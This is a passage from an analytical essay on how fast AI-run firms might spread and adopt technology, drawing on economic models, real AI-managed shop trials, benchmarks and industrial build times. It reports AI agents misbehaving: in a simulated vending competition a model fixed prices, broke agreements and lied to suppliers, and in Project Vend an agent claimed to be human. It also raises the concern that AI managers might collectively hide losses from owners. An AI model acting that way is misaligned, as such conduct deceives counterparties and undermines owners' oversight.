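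The copies could also bring what they learned back to a central AI. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives an example of how hard it is for people to pass on a skill. In 1985, engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita could not get a bread-making machine to knead properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, spent months as an apprentice to a hotel baker, then a year with the engineers building his twisting motion into the machine. Once an AI system has acquired a skill like this, another can get it by copying the first system's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Nobody has to explain the skill, although the first system still has to acquire it.

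Whole firms might multiply in the same way. Patel takes up a question from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why outstanding companies don't clone themselves and take over every industry, and answered that companies consist of people, whom nobody can copy. A restaurant chain can reproduce its menu and manuals in a new city, but not its best manager. An AI-run firm could send the same management to a hundred cities, see which branches did best and copy those. Better methods would spread because the firms using them multiplied, without anyone having to persuade other firms to adopt them. French cotton spinning also improved partly because bad mills closed, but that took decades.

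AI might also change the size of firms. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because organizing work internally can be cheaper than arranging every task through the market, and that they stop growing when organizing it internally becomes too costly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that the obstacles to unlimited growth seem to come from human limitations that AI doesn't share, and suggests that an economy of many specialized firms could suddenly become one with a few very large ones. Patel also expects bigger firms, but doubts that one would take over everything, because internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses in a market correct them.

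*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models competence, which makes an agent productive, separately from coordination, which determines how well a firm works as it grows. In the model, an organization of people with complementary skills can outperform AI even when the AI is more capable than the average person. If AI also becomes better at coordination, the market can shift abruptly towards large firms that rely mostly on AI. Human employment changes gradually when AI replaces workers inside mixed firms, and suddenly when AI firms outcompete human ones. Imas, Koh and Legg work at Google DeepMind. Their results come from a model, and there are no AI-run firms yet to test them on. But the model gives a reason to expect AI workers and AI-run firms to bypass the human causes of slow adoption at different speeds.

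Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs explain why a new firm would have an advantage. They picture a firm as a network of processes that turns inputs into products. The more these processes depend on one another, the harder they are to rearrange. An old firm has to rearrange its existing processes, while a new firm can start with the new arrangement. Building such arrangements has usually taken years, but they suggest that AI agents able to build their own organizational knowledge would shorten that time. They present these possibilities as a research agenda and don't estimate how likely they are. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the chapter appeared, though the company did not support the work.

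### What the argument takes for granted

An AI-run firm would need six things before it could do any of this. Better AI could supply two of them, the ability to learn on the job and to work reliably without supervision. The other four depend on people's decisions: access to capital, access to customers and suppliers, permission to operate, and owners who are willing to delegate. An AI worker in an existing firm needs fewer of these, because the employer already has money, customers and licences.

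Advanced AI can learn on the job by definition, so a critic can doubt that anyone will build it soon and still accept that it would remove the human causes of slow adoption.

The AI's reliability determines how many people a supposedly automated firm still needs. Suppose AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, and one person can check 100 of them. Checking everything takes 100 people, while checking one decision in a hundred takes one. "Some Simple Economics of AGI", as summarized by Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 447*, concludes that when machines do most tasks, people's ability to control and benefit from the economy will depend on how well they monitor and verify the machines' work. If AI makes rare but ruinous mistakes, human checkers become the bottleneck. Even a perfectly reliable system would need a record of good work before its owner could safely dismiss the checkers.

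An AI-run bookkeeping firm might need little capital because it could rent computers by the hour, but an AI-run steelmaker would need a steelworks. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs think AI might let start-ups do more with less money, so investors could back more of them. They also point out that large firms may have better access to computing power and closer ties to AI developers. If a few companies controlled the best AI, they could charge the new firms enough to take much of their profit.

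Customers and suppliers have to be willing to deal with an AI-only firm. The consultancy BCG gives the example of a new insurer with no human staff. People might doubt that it would pay their claims. Better AI could answer their questions and settle small claims in minutes, but the insurer would still need years to build a record of paying large ones. BCG sells advice to worried executives, so it has reason to make AI-only competitors seem both threatening and manageable. Even so, its article, which includes figures up to September 2025, acknowledged that no true AI-only firm existed.

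Permission to operate depends on the law, because a firm needs licences and somebody who can legally sign contracts. BCG expects human founders to take on the legal responsibilities for the foreseeable future. AI-run firms could then start operating if their founders accepted liability for decisions they hadn't made.

Finally, owners have to let AI make decisions. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs note that tasks with a clear measure of success are easier to delegate to machines. An owner can quickly see whether deliveries arrive on time but not whether a five-year strategy is sound, so they might hand over the whole delivery schedule in a month and keep control of strategy for years. A firm that waits for a human board to approve each new technology would keep part of the delay that AI is supposed to remove.

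### How fast new firms could take a market

Even if all six conditions held, AI-run firms would start small. As with the bold adopters, the relevant measure is their odds, the ratio of their sales to everyone else's. If they have 0.1% of sales, their odds are 0.1 to 99.9, or 1 to 999. To reach half the market, where the odds are 1 to 1, their odds must grow 999-fold. That takes almost exactly ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

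| Doublings of the odds | Share of the market | Time at one every six months | Time at one a year | Time at one every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3% | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 7 | 11% | 3.5 years | 7 years | 14 years |
| 10 | 51% | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 13 | 89% | 6.5 years | 13 years | 26 years |

Steady doubling of the odds gives the same logistic curve that describes the spread of hybrid corn. After five of the ten doublings, AI-run firms have only 3% of the market, so a sceptic could reasonably conclude that little was happening. If the first firm started with only 0.001% of the market, it would need between six and seven more doublings, which would add over three years at the fastest rate in the table.

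Later doublings add much more sales than early ones. In a market worth $100 billion a year, the first doubling adds $100 million of sales and the tenth adds about $17 billion. A bookkeeping firm might add that much in six months by renting more computers, but a building firm could not, because it would have to find the crews, machines and materials for thousands of additional houses.

The replacement of horses by cars shows roughly how fast a large change has happened. RethinkX's *Myth*, an article by a research group that predicts rapid technological disruption, reports that horses went from the vast majority of road travel to a tiny fraction in fifteen years. It gives no exact shares. If horses fell from 90% to 10%, the ratio of car to horse travel rose 81-fold, doubling about every 2.4 years. If they fell from 95% to 5%, it doubled about every 1.8 years. At those rates, cars would take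 18 to 24 years to go from 0.1% of road travel to half.

New carmakers displaced an older industry, taking much of this business from people who bred horses, stabled them or built carriages. But cars were a different product, and they needed roads and fuel. An AI-run insurer would sell a familiar product over existing networks, so it might grow faster. But customers would have less reason to switch to it, since two insurance policies differ less obviously than a car and a horse. The fifteen years also leave out the slow start, because the first cars date from 1885.

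Replacement can be much slower where newcomers have little chance to compete. The American telephone business took nearly a century to change to automatic switchboards, according to The Dispatch. AT&T dominated the business during that time, so callers who were tired of waiting for an operator often had no other company to switch to.

Most markets are somewhere in between, and inefficient firms survive for a long time in many of them. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post about slow AI adoption, accepts that very productive and much less productive firms coexist in the same industry, but raises the question of whether this would continue if the gap became large enough. A new firm that charges 5% less than its competitors may struggle to win customers who dislike change, while one that charges half as much could grow until it ran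 out of staff or equipment, and AI staff would be easy to add.

The same post points out that counting workers could hide such a change. Suppose an AI-run firm employs 20 people and has 30% of a market, while its competitors employ 20,000 and have the rest. A survey of workers would find only one in a thousand at the AI-run firm.

### Where the argument is vulnerable

The comparison with immigrants leaves out how much of the world is already built for people. The engineer in Toronto can open a bank account and sign a lease, and her employer knows roughly what to expect from her. This matters less for AI workers, which could use their employers' accounts and contracts, than for AI-run firms. A more serious problem is that Byrnes chose the immigrants who fit in fastest. A foreign surgeon may have to requalify for years before she can operate, however skilled she is. Her case suggests that skilled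 people can start work quickly where employers are free to hire whom they like, but much more slowly where someone else has to approve.

The number of AI workers also matters. A department of 30 people can easily absorb one new colleague, but if its manager announces that 300 AI workers will start on Monday, the 30 will want to know what happens to their jobs. A new AI-run firm avoids this conflict because it has no such staff. The two forms of the argument support each other because existing firms that refuse to change leave more room for new ones.

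Existing firms do have assets that newcomers lack. Patel accepts that when anyone can copy talent, the remaining advantage will be data and intellectual property. In his example, General Motors could obtain engineers as good as Tesla's, but not Tesla's self-driving software or the driving records used to train it. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs ask how long it would take AI to uncover a competitor's secrets. If it took only weeks, old firms would lose this protection, but so would any new firm that invented something better.

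Contracts may protect old firms from AI-run competitors for only a few years, but customers' reluctance to switch can protect them for far longer. If a third of an industry's contracts expire each year and every customer switches to an AI-run firm as soon as possible, the old firms keep 67% of the market after one year and 44% after two. But if only one in ten of the customers who are free to switch does so, the old firms lose about 3% of their business a year and keep more than half for 20 years.

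BCG suggests that established firms could also sell newcomers what they need. A manufacturer could make goods that an AI-run firm designs and sells, or an established insurer could guarantee a new insurer's policies. This would spare the newcomer years of building factories or a reputation. However, the established firm would take a share of the profit, and it would still adopt new machinery in its factories at its usual pace.

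A more serious problem is that AI managers may not pursue the owners' aims. Much of Patel's case for AI-run firms depends on staff who all want the same thing, which helps the owners only if they want it too. He expects conflict between shareholders and managers to worsen, because AI managers would know almost everything about the company while shareholders would know no more than they do today. When a human manager hides losses, a colleague may notice and object, but if copies of one system fill every post and that system tends to hide losses, they may all help. Byrnes is very pessimistic about the motives of future AI, so his claim that it could integrate rapidly is partly a warning.

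Owners already delegate to human executives whose aims differ from theirs, and use audits and spending limits to control them. They could do the same with AI managers, or have a different AI system check the accounts. These precautions would restore some delay, since somebody would have to read the audits and decide how to respond. Firms that waste their owners' money also suffer in the market, but an AI manager could spend the money before that happens. The authority owners give AI managers will therefore probably depend on how well they can verify the managers' actions, and a cautious owner might accept a slower firm in exchange for closer checks.

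Finally, old firms can copy new ones or buy them. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs expect that any structure one founder could create with many AI employees would soon face competition, because others could use the same cheap AI. If imitation is too easy, founders may earn little from going first and investors may hesitate to back them. But copying would speed adoption across the industry, even if the first AI-run firm never grew large. Buying could speed or slow adoption, since the buyer might expand the new firm or close it to protect its older business.

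BCG recommends a variant in which an old company sets up a separate business around AI, gives it the work that suits AI best and expands it over time. This avoids redesigning the old organization while it is still running. The new business would also start with customers and a trusted name, so it could begin with, say, 3% of a market instead of 0.1%, which would save about five doublings. The company would still have to decide how quickly to move customers across and when to close the old departments, and the managers of those departments would be best placed to delay these decisions.

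## What trials of AI-run businesses have shown

No AI-run firm has yet competed for a whole market, but since 2025 a few companies have put AI agents in charge of small, real shops. Researchers have also tested agents in simulated businesses and on freelance projects. These trials give some direct evidence on two assumptions behind the bypass argument: that AI can learn a particular job, and that it can then do the job reliably without supervision.

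### A gift shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, opened a gift shop called Andon Market in San Francisco on April 1, 2026. Its manager is Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, internet access and a company credit card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Luna chose the stock, advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and hired three people.

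People do more in Andon Labs's businesses than Lukas Petersson, one of its founders, suggested when he told Fortune (2026) that they have zero human "decision-makers". Employees open the shop, fill the shelves and greet customers. Andon Labs helped with the permits, legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, and its founders took on the three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post written by the AI agent Luna, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input, but adds that Luna takes broken tools and uncertain questions of strategy to "the Board". This is the agent's own account of its independence, so it deserves some caution.

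The shop has lost money throughout. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* put the loss at about $13,000 in the first weeks, when Luna calculated that the shop needed to make around $500 a day to break even. After four months the loss was $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report. The loss grew by nearly $500 a day between the two reports, so the shop was earning very little of what it needed to cover its costs, unless those costs had risen a lot.

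Those losses are weaker evidence about AI than they look, because Andon Labs ran no second shop with a human manager and the same budget, and many new boutiques lose money in their first summer. The employees' observations of Luna are more informative. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. It offered to send an employee an advance through a payment account it didn't have, and it posted someone's salary where all the staff could read it. One employee told the Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

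In August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A current employee confirmed the dismissal to Pirate Wires. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it for months, and it recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Reports differ on what Luna had done before that. The conversation logs that Andon Labs published include repeated warnings and extra training, while the Times found that Luna responded to lateness with little more than "no worries".

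Petersson concluded that agents often fail to act unless someone prompts them. This may be a more serious obstacle to technology adoption than leniency. The bypass argument depends on AI managers looking for better methods, and a manager that enforces its own rules only when asked is unlikely to notice that a competitor has bought a better machine.

### A café that changed managers

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by an AI agent called Mona and staffed by people. Fortune reports that Mona advertised a barista job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers, all without help. Mona was much worse at buying supplies. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When staff told Mona there was no stove, it suggested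 using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

Mona first ran on Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported that by early May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an Israeli news report, states that the café spent about $38,000 and earned about $9,000 during the months under Gemini. Some of that spending presumably went on setting up the café.

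Andon Labs then moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to see how the new model would run the café. The new Mona was careful with money. When the reporter for Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) visited in June, Mona was checking stock down to the box and asking the barista why a table hadn't bought cinnamon buns, although Mona hadn't ordered any for the café. Most of the menu was also unavailable. This wasn't a fair comparison of the two models, because the second took over a café with less money and a shelf full of stock the first had ordered by mistake.

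The change of model supports one part of the case for AI-run firms. A company that wants a more careful manager normally has to recruit one and wait while they learn the business. Andon Labs changed Mona's habits by switching the model, and the staff noticed the difference immediately. However, people outside the café's management made the decision to switch, and the new habits caused a new problem.

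### How people improved an office shop

Andon Labs had started with vending machines in offices. The best-documented of these trials is Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop at Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which Anthropic called Claudius, had to manage the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

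The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), went better. With newer Claude models, the shop grew to four vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. It still couldn't reliably make a profit on even the most popular items. People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Claudius had to go through a person for every purchase because Anthropic had given it no way to pay.

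It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the models, because Anthropic and Andon Labs also reorganized the business. They gave Claudius software for tracking customers, a stock list that always showed what the shop had paid for each item, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. One of the most effective changes was a rule that Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers, because it had tended to promise low prices and quick delivery on the spot. These were complementary investments, and people worked out which ones the shop needed. To remove the delay of reorganization, advanced AI will have to notice and fix such problems itself.

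The attempt to have AI supervise AI was less successful. Anthropic installed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and stop Claudius from giving away the profits. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash, and says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Patel's imagined firm, with copies of one executive in every management post, would be vulnerable to the same problem on a far larger scale.

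Anthropic's staff also tested how easily they could trick the agents. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Another employee persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that a vote had made a colleague the real chief executive. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated their own machine into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Few real customers would try this hard over a can of soda, but a firm with millions in its account would attract people who tried much harder.

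### A simulated year of trading

Simulations are cheaper to run than real shops, and researchers can repeat them under the same conditions. In Vending-Bench 2, another Andon Labs test, an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. According to Epoch AI, which tracks the results, this version includes dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, and the headline score is the average of five runs.

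In a simulation that Andon Labs reported in summer 2026, three newer models managed rival vending machines on the same street and could email one another under false names. They soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it achieved this partly by breaking 11 agreements and lying to suppliers.

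Luna was so obliging that it neglected profit, whereas Opus 5 pursued a higher balance by fixing prices with competitors and lying to suppliers. Price-fixing is illegal in the United States, and a real supplier who has been lied to can refuse the next order or sue. The simulation had no courts, and its suppliers could respond only in the ways its designers had thought of. The result is therefore decent evidence that a model can pursue a commercial goal coherently for a simulated year, but a poor guide to what a real firm with the same manager would earn.

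### Freelance projects at professional standard

The Remote Labor Index tests finished work rather than management. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the average cost to $633. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* defines the automation rate as the share of projects that pass.

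When the index came out in 2025, the best agent produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Better models account for only part of the increase, because the testers also gave the agents more time, better software and a larger budget, and paired each one with a second agent that criticized its work before submission.

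A client couldn't yet save much by sending every project to Fable 5. The testers allowed it up to $150 a project, so 100 projects might cost as much as $15,000 and yield about 16 results that a client would accept. Each usable result would then cost up to $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer, and someone would still have to identify the usable ones. If the client knew in advance which projects the agent could do, those would cost at most $150 each.

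Identifying the good work is difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and calibrated it using older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had accepted 6.3%. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the three-dimensional model it was meant to depict was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the model to see this, and operating professional software is among the things current agents do worst. Patel's plan to test one AI bookkeeper thoroughly and then copy it depends on a reliable test, which still requires human experts for this kind of work.

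The index also leaves out much of what an employee does. Scale Labs excluded projects that required dealing with clients or waiting months to see whether the work had succeeded, and a clear brief spares the freelancer the work of finding out what the client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness, but warn that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over the whole job, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained.

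### What this means for the bypass argument

The AI models tested so far could not run a business reliably without supervision. Every real shop depended on people to correct its AI manager, and most of the failures were ordinary, such as forgetting a policy or buying food that nobody could cook. Mona could have asked the barista what equipment its kitchen had, and Luna had its own attendance policy on file. Neither result counts against advanced AI, but both suggest that current agents are still poor at learning on the job.

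The trials support the more modest claim that AI can already carry out a wide range of management tasks, including hiring. They also suggest the weaknesses may not last. Project Vend went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year, although people helped, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly.

The trials provide little evidence for the premises that depend on other people. Applicants accepted jobs under an AI manager, but a human-owned company had guaranteed their wages. Andon Labs entrusted Luna with $100,000 because it wanted to learn how AI behaves, so its willingness to delegate is weak evidence that an owner who needs the money back would do the same. Permission also still depended on people. ynet notes that signing contracts or dealing with the authorities in Sweden usually requires an electronic identity tied to a personal number, which Mona couldn't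 obtain. No trial has tested whether an AI-run firm could raise capital, grow large or take customers from established competitors.

None of these trials has tested how quickly an AI-run firm adopts new technology. The closest example is from Project Vend, where the agents had trouble making money on engraved tungsten cubes until Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which let the business do the engraving itself. A proper test would give an AI manager and a human manager the same workshop and budget, wait for a useful new tool to come on the market, and record how long each took to find it, buy it and start using it.

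## Building, replacing and testing physical things

Physical delays would remain even if AI did all the learning and reorganizing. An AI manager might decide to buy a better welding machine within an hour of learning about it, but its workshop might already have a machine with ten good years left, and the maker might need six months to build the new one. Nobody could be sure how the new machine would behave after ten years, because none had run that long. These delays could still shrink, because part of the time goes into drawing plans, scheduling crews and choosing what to test, and AI could do that work.

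### Replacing equipment that still works

If owners bought a new type of machine only when an old one wore out, and 5% of the remaining old machines wore out each year, the share of old machines left after n years would be 0.95ⁿ. That is about half after 14 years and a tenth after 45. The new type would therefore take about 45 years to make up 90% of the industry's machines, even if every owner wanted it from the first day. That time depends on how machines wear out. If each old machine lasted exactly 20 years and the industry started with equal numbers of every age, half would be gone after 10 years and all of them after 20.

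Owners don't have to wait for equipment to wear out. The economist W. E. G. Salter worked out that an owner should close a working plant once its running cost is higher than the full cost of a new one. Running cost covers energy, materials, labour and repairs. Full cost also includes a yearly charge that repays the cost of construction with interest. The owner should ignore what the old plant cost to build, because that money is gone whether or not the plant runs.

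| | Running cost per tonne | Building charge per tonne | Cost that matters for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old plant | $80 | already spent | $80 |
| Somewhat better new plant | $60 | $30 | $90 |
| Much better new plant | $40 | $30 | $70 |

The somewhat better plant would save $20 a tonne in running costs, but the owner should still keep the old one, as would a perfectly informed AI manager. With the much better plant, competition eventually pushes the price towards $70, at which the old plant loses $10 on every tonne, even if it opened only last year. A large enough improvement therefore means that adoption no longer has to wait for old plants to wear out. It still has to wait for construction, because the price stays high and the old plants keep running until there are enough new ones to supply the market.

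If AI produces bigger inventions, more of them will pass Salter's test. AI could also cut the cost of designing and building a plant, which would lower the building charge. But it could make old plants cheaper to run too, which might lengthen the life of some old equipment. If better scheduling and maintenance saved the old plant $15 a tonne, its running cost would fall to $65, and even the much better new plant would no longer replace it.

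New machines also become the majority sooner when an industry is growing. If 5% of the old machines wear out each year, new ones make up half of the total after about 14 years without growth, but after about seven if capacity grows by 5% a year. How quickly an industry can grow depends on how fast people, or robots, can build.

### How long building takes

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) collected build times for factories. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint, although ten to twelve is more common. Similar projects take two years or more in most Western countries, where converting an existing plant can be much faster. For example, Ford took eight to ten months to switch its 3-million-square-foot Louisville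 plant to electric vehicles.

Concrete sets as fast in Ohio as in Shanghai, so most of the extra year in the West probably comes from other causes, such as permits, smaller crews and more distant suppliers. The Shanghai figure also starts at groundbreaking, so it leaves out the time Tesla spent choosing a site and getting permission. Within the remaining months, setting up the production line matters more than putting up the building. Technicians have to install precision machines, check their accuracy and develop the manufacturing process. AI could work out much of the process in simulation during construction and plan the work so that no crew stood idle, but adjusting the machines would still have to wait until they arrived.

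Other kinds of building involve different mixes of physical work and paperwork. A chip plant needs clean rooms and machines that work to within nanometres, so installing and adjusting equipment takes up much of its schedule. A data center is a simpler building full of equipment that arrives finished, and its owner may wait longer for a power connection than for the building. Part of that wait is spent in a queue while the utility studies how each new customer would affect the network. AI could do such a study in minutes. But if the study finds that the network needs a new line or substation, someone still has to make the transformers and put up the towers.

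Robot factories also need parts. Most, including batteries and cameras, are plentiful, but some types of reducer are scarce. Reducers are precise gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint, and a humanoid robot contains 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world makes enough of the scarcest types for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. A company that suddenly opened ten robot factories would soon run out of reducers.

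Denain and Rivière assume in their main scenario that robots become able to do most manual work and demand for them surges at the end of 2027. They consider it clearly achievable to be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausible to be making 5 to 10 million, compared with about 16,000 in 2025. They also assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion and that robots don't help to build it, so their figures include some delay that AI might remove.

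### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in their 2025 essay, *The Industrial Explosion*, that output might grow much faster if robots could build factories and more robots. They describe three stages, which Davidson and MacAskill also discuss in a podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?* In the first stage, AI directs human workers. For example, an untrained person might repair a pump while an AI system watches through a camera and explains each step. Davidson and Hadshar thought this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

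In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that robots and their factories could then double in number about once a year with existing physical technology. They expected later doublings to come faster, because manufacturing costs have tended to fall by a steady percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The third stage is atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. The weekly figure is speculative because no factory works this way, whereas readers can check the yearly figure against data on existing industry.

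In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) made a similar estimate from the US government's input-output tables for 2017. These record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. Companion tables record the equipment each industry holds. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it feeds everything it makes back into production.

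Binder found that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive would hardly change the result. Most of the speed comes from reinvestment. Today people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have no workers. With robot workers, even an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

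These rates apply once the economy is automated, and getting there would take longer. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time, because robots and the machine tools for making more of them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

His calculation assumes that AI can do all the work people do at computers and can also control robots well enough for mining, construction and factory work. Some tasks may be hard to automate, but Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before there was a shortage of workers, because everyone who had done the other 19 could move to the remaining one. This depends on the task being easy to learn, and the shortage would come much sooner if it took ten years of training.

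Raw materials are a smaller obstacle than they seem. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so it could become far more expensive without slowing growth much. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Binder also considers slow diffusion, but thinks a few years of delay matter little when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will happen at all, but less helpful for estimating adoption lags, because a few years may be the entire lag.

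Explosive growth would shorten adoption lags mainly by making equipment newer on average. In an economy whose capacity doubles every year, about half of all equipment is less than a year old. If builders always install the latest design, a new process reaches about half of total capacity within a year of being ready, without anyone scrapping a working machine. Replacing old equipment, which takes decades in a slowly growing industry, would hardly delay adoption.

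### Wartime production as a check

Several times, war has made governments want one product almost regardless of cost. Denain and Rivière compared how fast output grew before and after such shocks. The last column of the table converts their figures into doubling times.

| Product | Output compared with the previous year, before | The same, after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
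| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | under 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about the same | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about the same | 1.7 times | 16 months |

American car factories switched to making military vehicles, which saved the time needed to put up new buildings. There was no large synthetic rubber industry to convert, and building one from almost nothing took four years, even with government money. Its output doubled every five months, which looks less impressive given how little it produced at the start.

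Output of complex goods can therefore double in less than a year, and keep doubling that fast for several years. But a country can double its output of tanks by taking factories, steel and workers away from cars, which wouldn't work for the whole economy at once. The wartime record supports Denain and Rivière's forecast for robots better than it supports a yearly doubling of the whole economy. It doesn't rule out that yearly doubling, because wartime factories needed human workers, while Binder's economy could manufacture its own workers.

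### Tests that take time

A finished machine may still need testing, and some tests take as long as the process they measure. Corn breeders get one result per harvest, as did the farmers who tried hybrid seed. To learn how a variety survives drought, breeders have to wait for a dry year or create dry conditions.

Adding plots speeds up plant breeding only up to a point. A breeder with 1,000 plots can compare 1,000 varieties in one season, but can't cross the best of them until that season ends. If a good variety takes ten rounds of crossing and selection, and each round takes a year, the work takes ten years however many plots there are. Breeders can already fit in a second round each year by planting in the other hemisphere. AI could save more time by predicting which crosses would do well. If that cut the number of rounds from ten to three, the breeder would finish in three years, or a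 year and a half with two seasons a year.

Running 1,000 pumps for a year gives the maker enough data to estimate how many will fail in their first year, but almost none on how many will wear out in their tenth. Engineers speed up wear tests by running pumps hotter or faster than normal, which works if the added stress causes the same failures as age. AI could improve the physical models behind these tests and notice early signs of damage that a technician would miss.

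Buyers often don't need to wait for test results. A factory can install an untested pump, inspect it every month and replace it if it starts to leak, so testing and adoption happen together. This is less acceptable when a failure could kill someone, so developers then have to start small and expand only as evidence builds up.

### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of this limit, in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes. Better software lets cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which developers use to improve the software. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in a few hours. The process took over two decades for cars because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last. Narayanan argues more generally in his slides that AI now has to learn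 by doing, so slow adoption also slows innovation.

Rounds of this kind can take years in total, even when each is much larger than the last. Suppose a developer starts with a round of 10,000 miles of driving, can safely drive ten times as far in each new round, and needs two years per round. It would take four more rounds, or eight years, to complete a round of 100 million miles. AI could analyse the results overnight, but the cars would still have to drive those miles.

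The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. It argues that AI takes much longer because it needs far more data to learn the same thing, and that there is no reason to assume this will always be true. An AI that could learn from less data would need fewer rounds of practice.

This is a good answer to the claim that *learning* to drive must take decades, but showing that a car is safe takes just as many miles of testing whether it learned in 20 hours or 20 years. If a fleet has p fatal crashes per mile on average, the chance that it drives n miles without one is about e^(-pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 3. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it does better, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal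 crash. A hundred test cars that each drove 1,000 miles a week would need 58 years to cover that distance.

People let teenagers drive after a short test partly because they already know roughly how teenagers drive. A teenager's dangerous habit is also limited to one car, while a fault in shared software affects the entire fleet.

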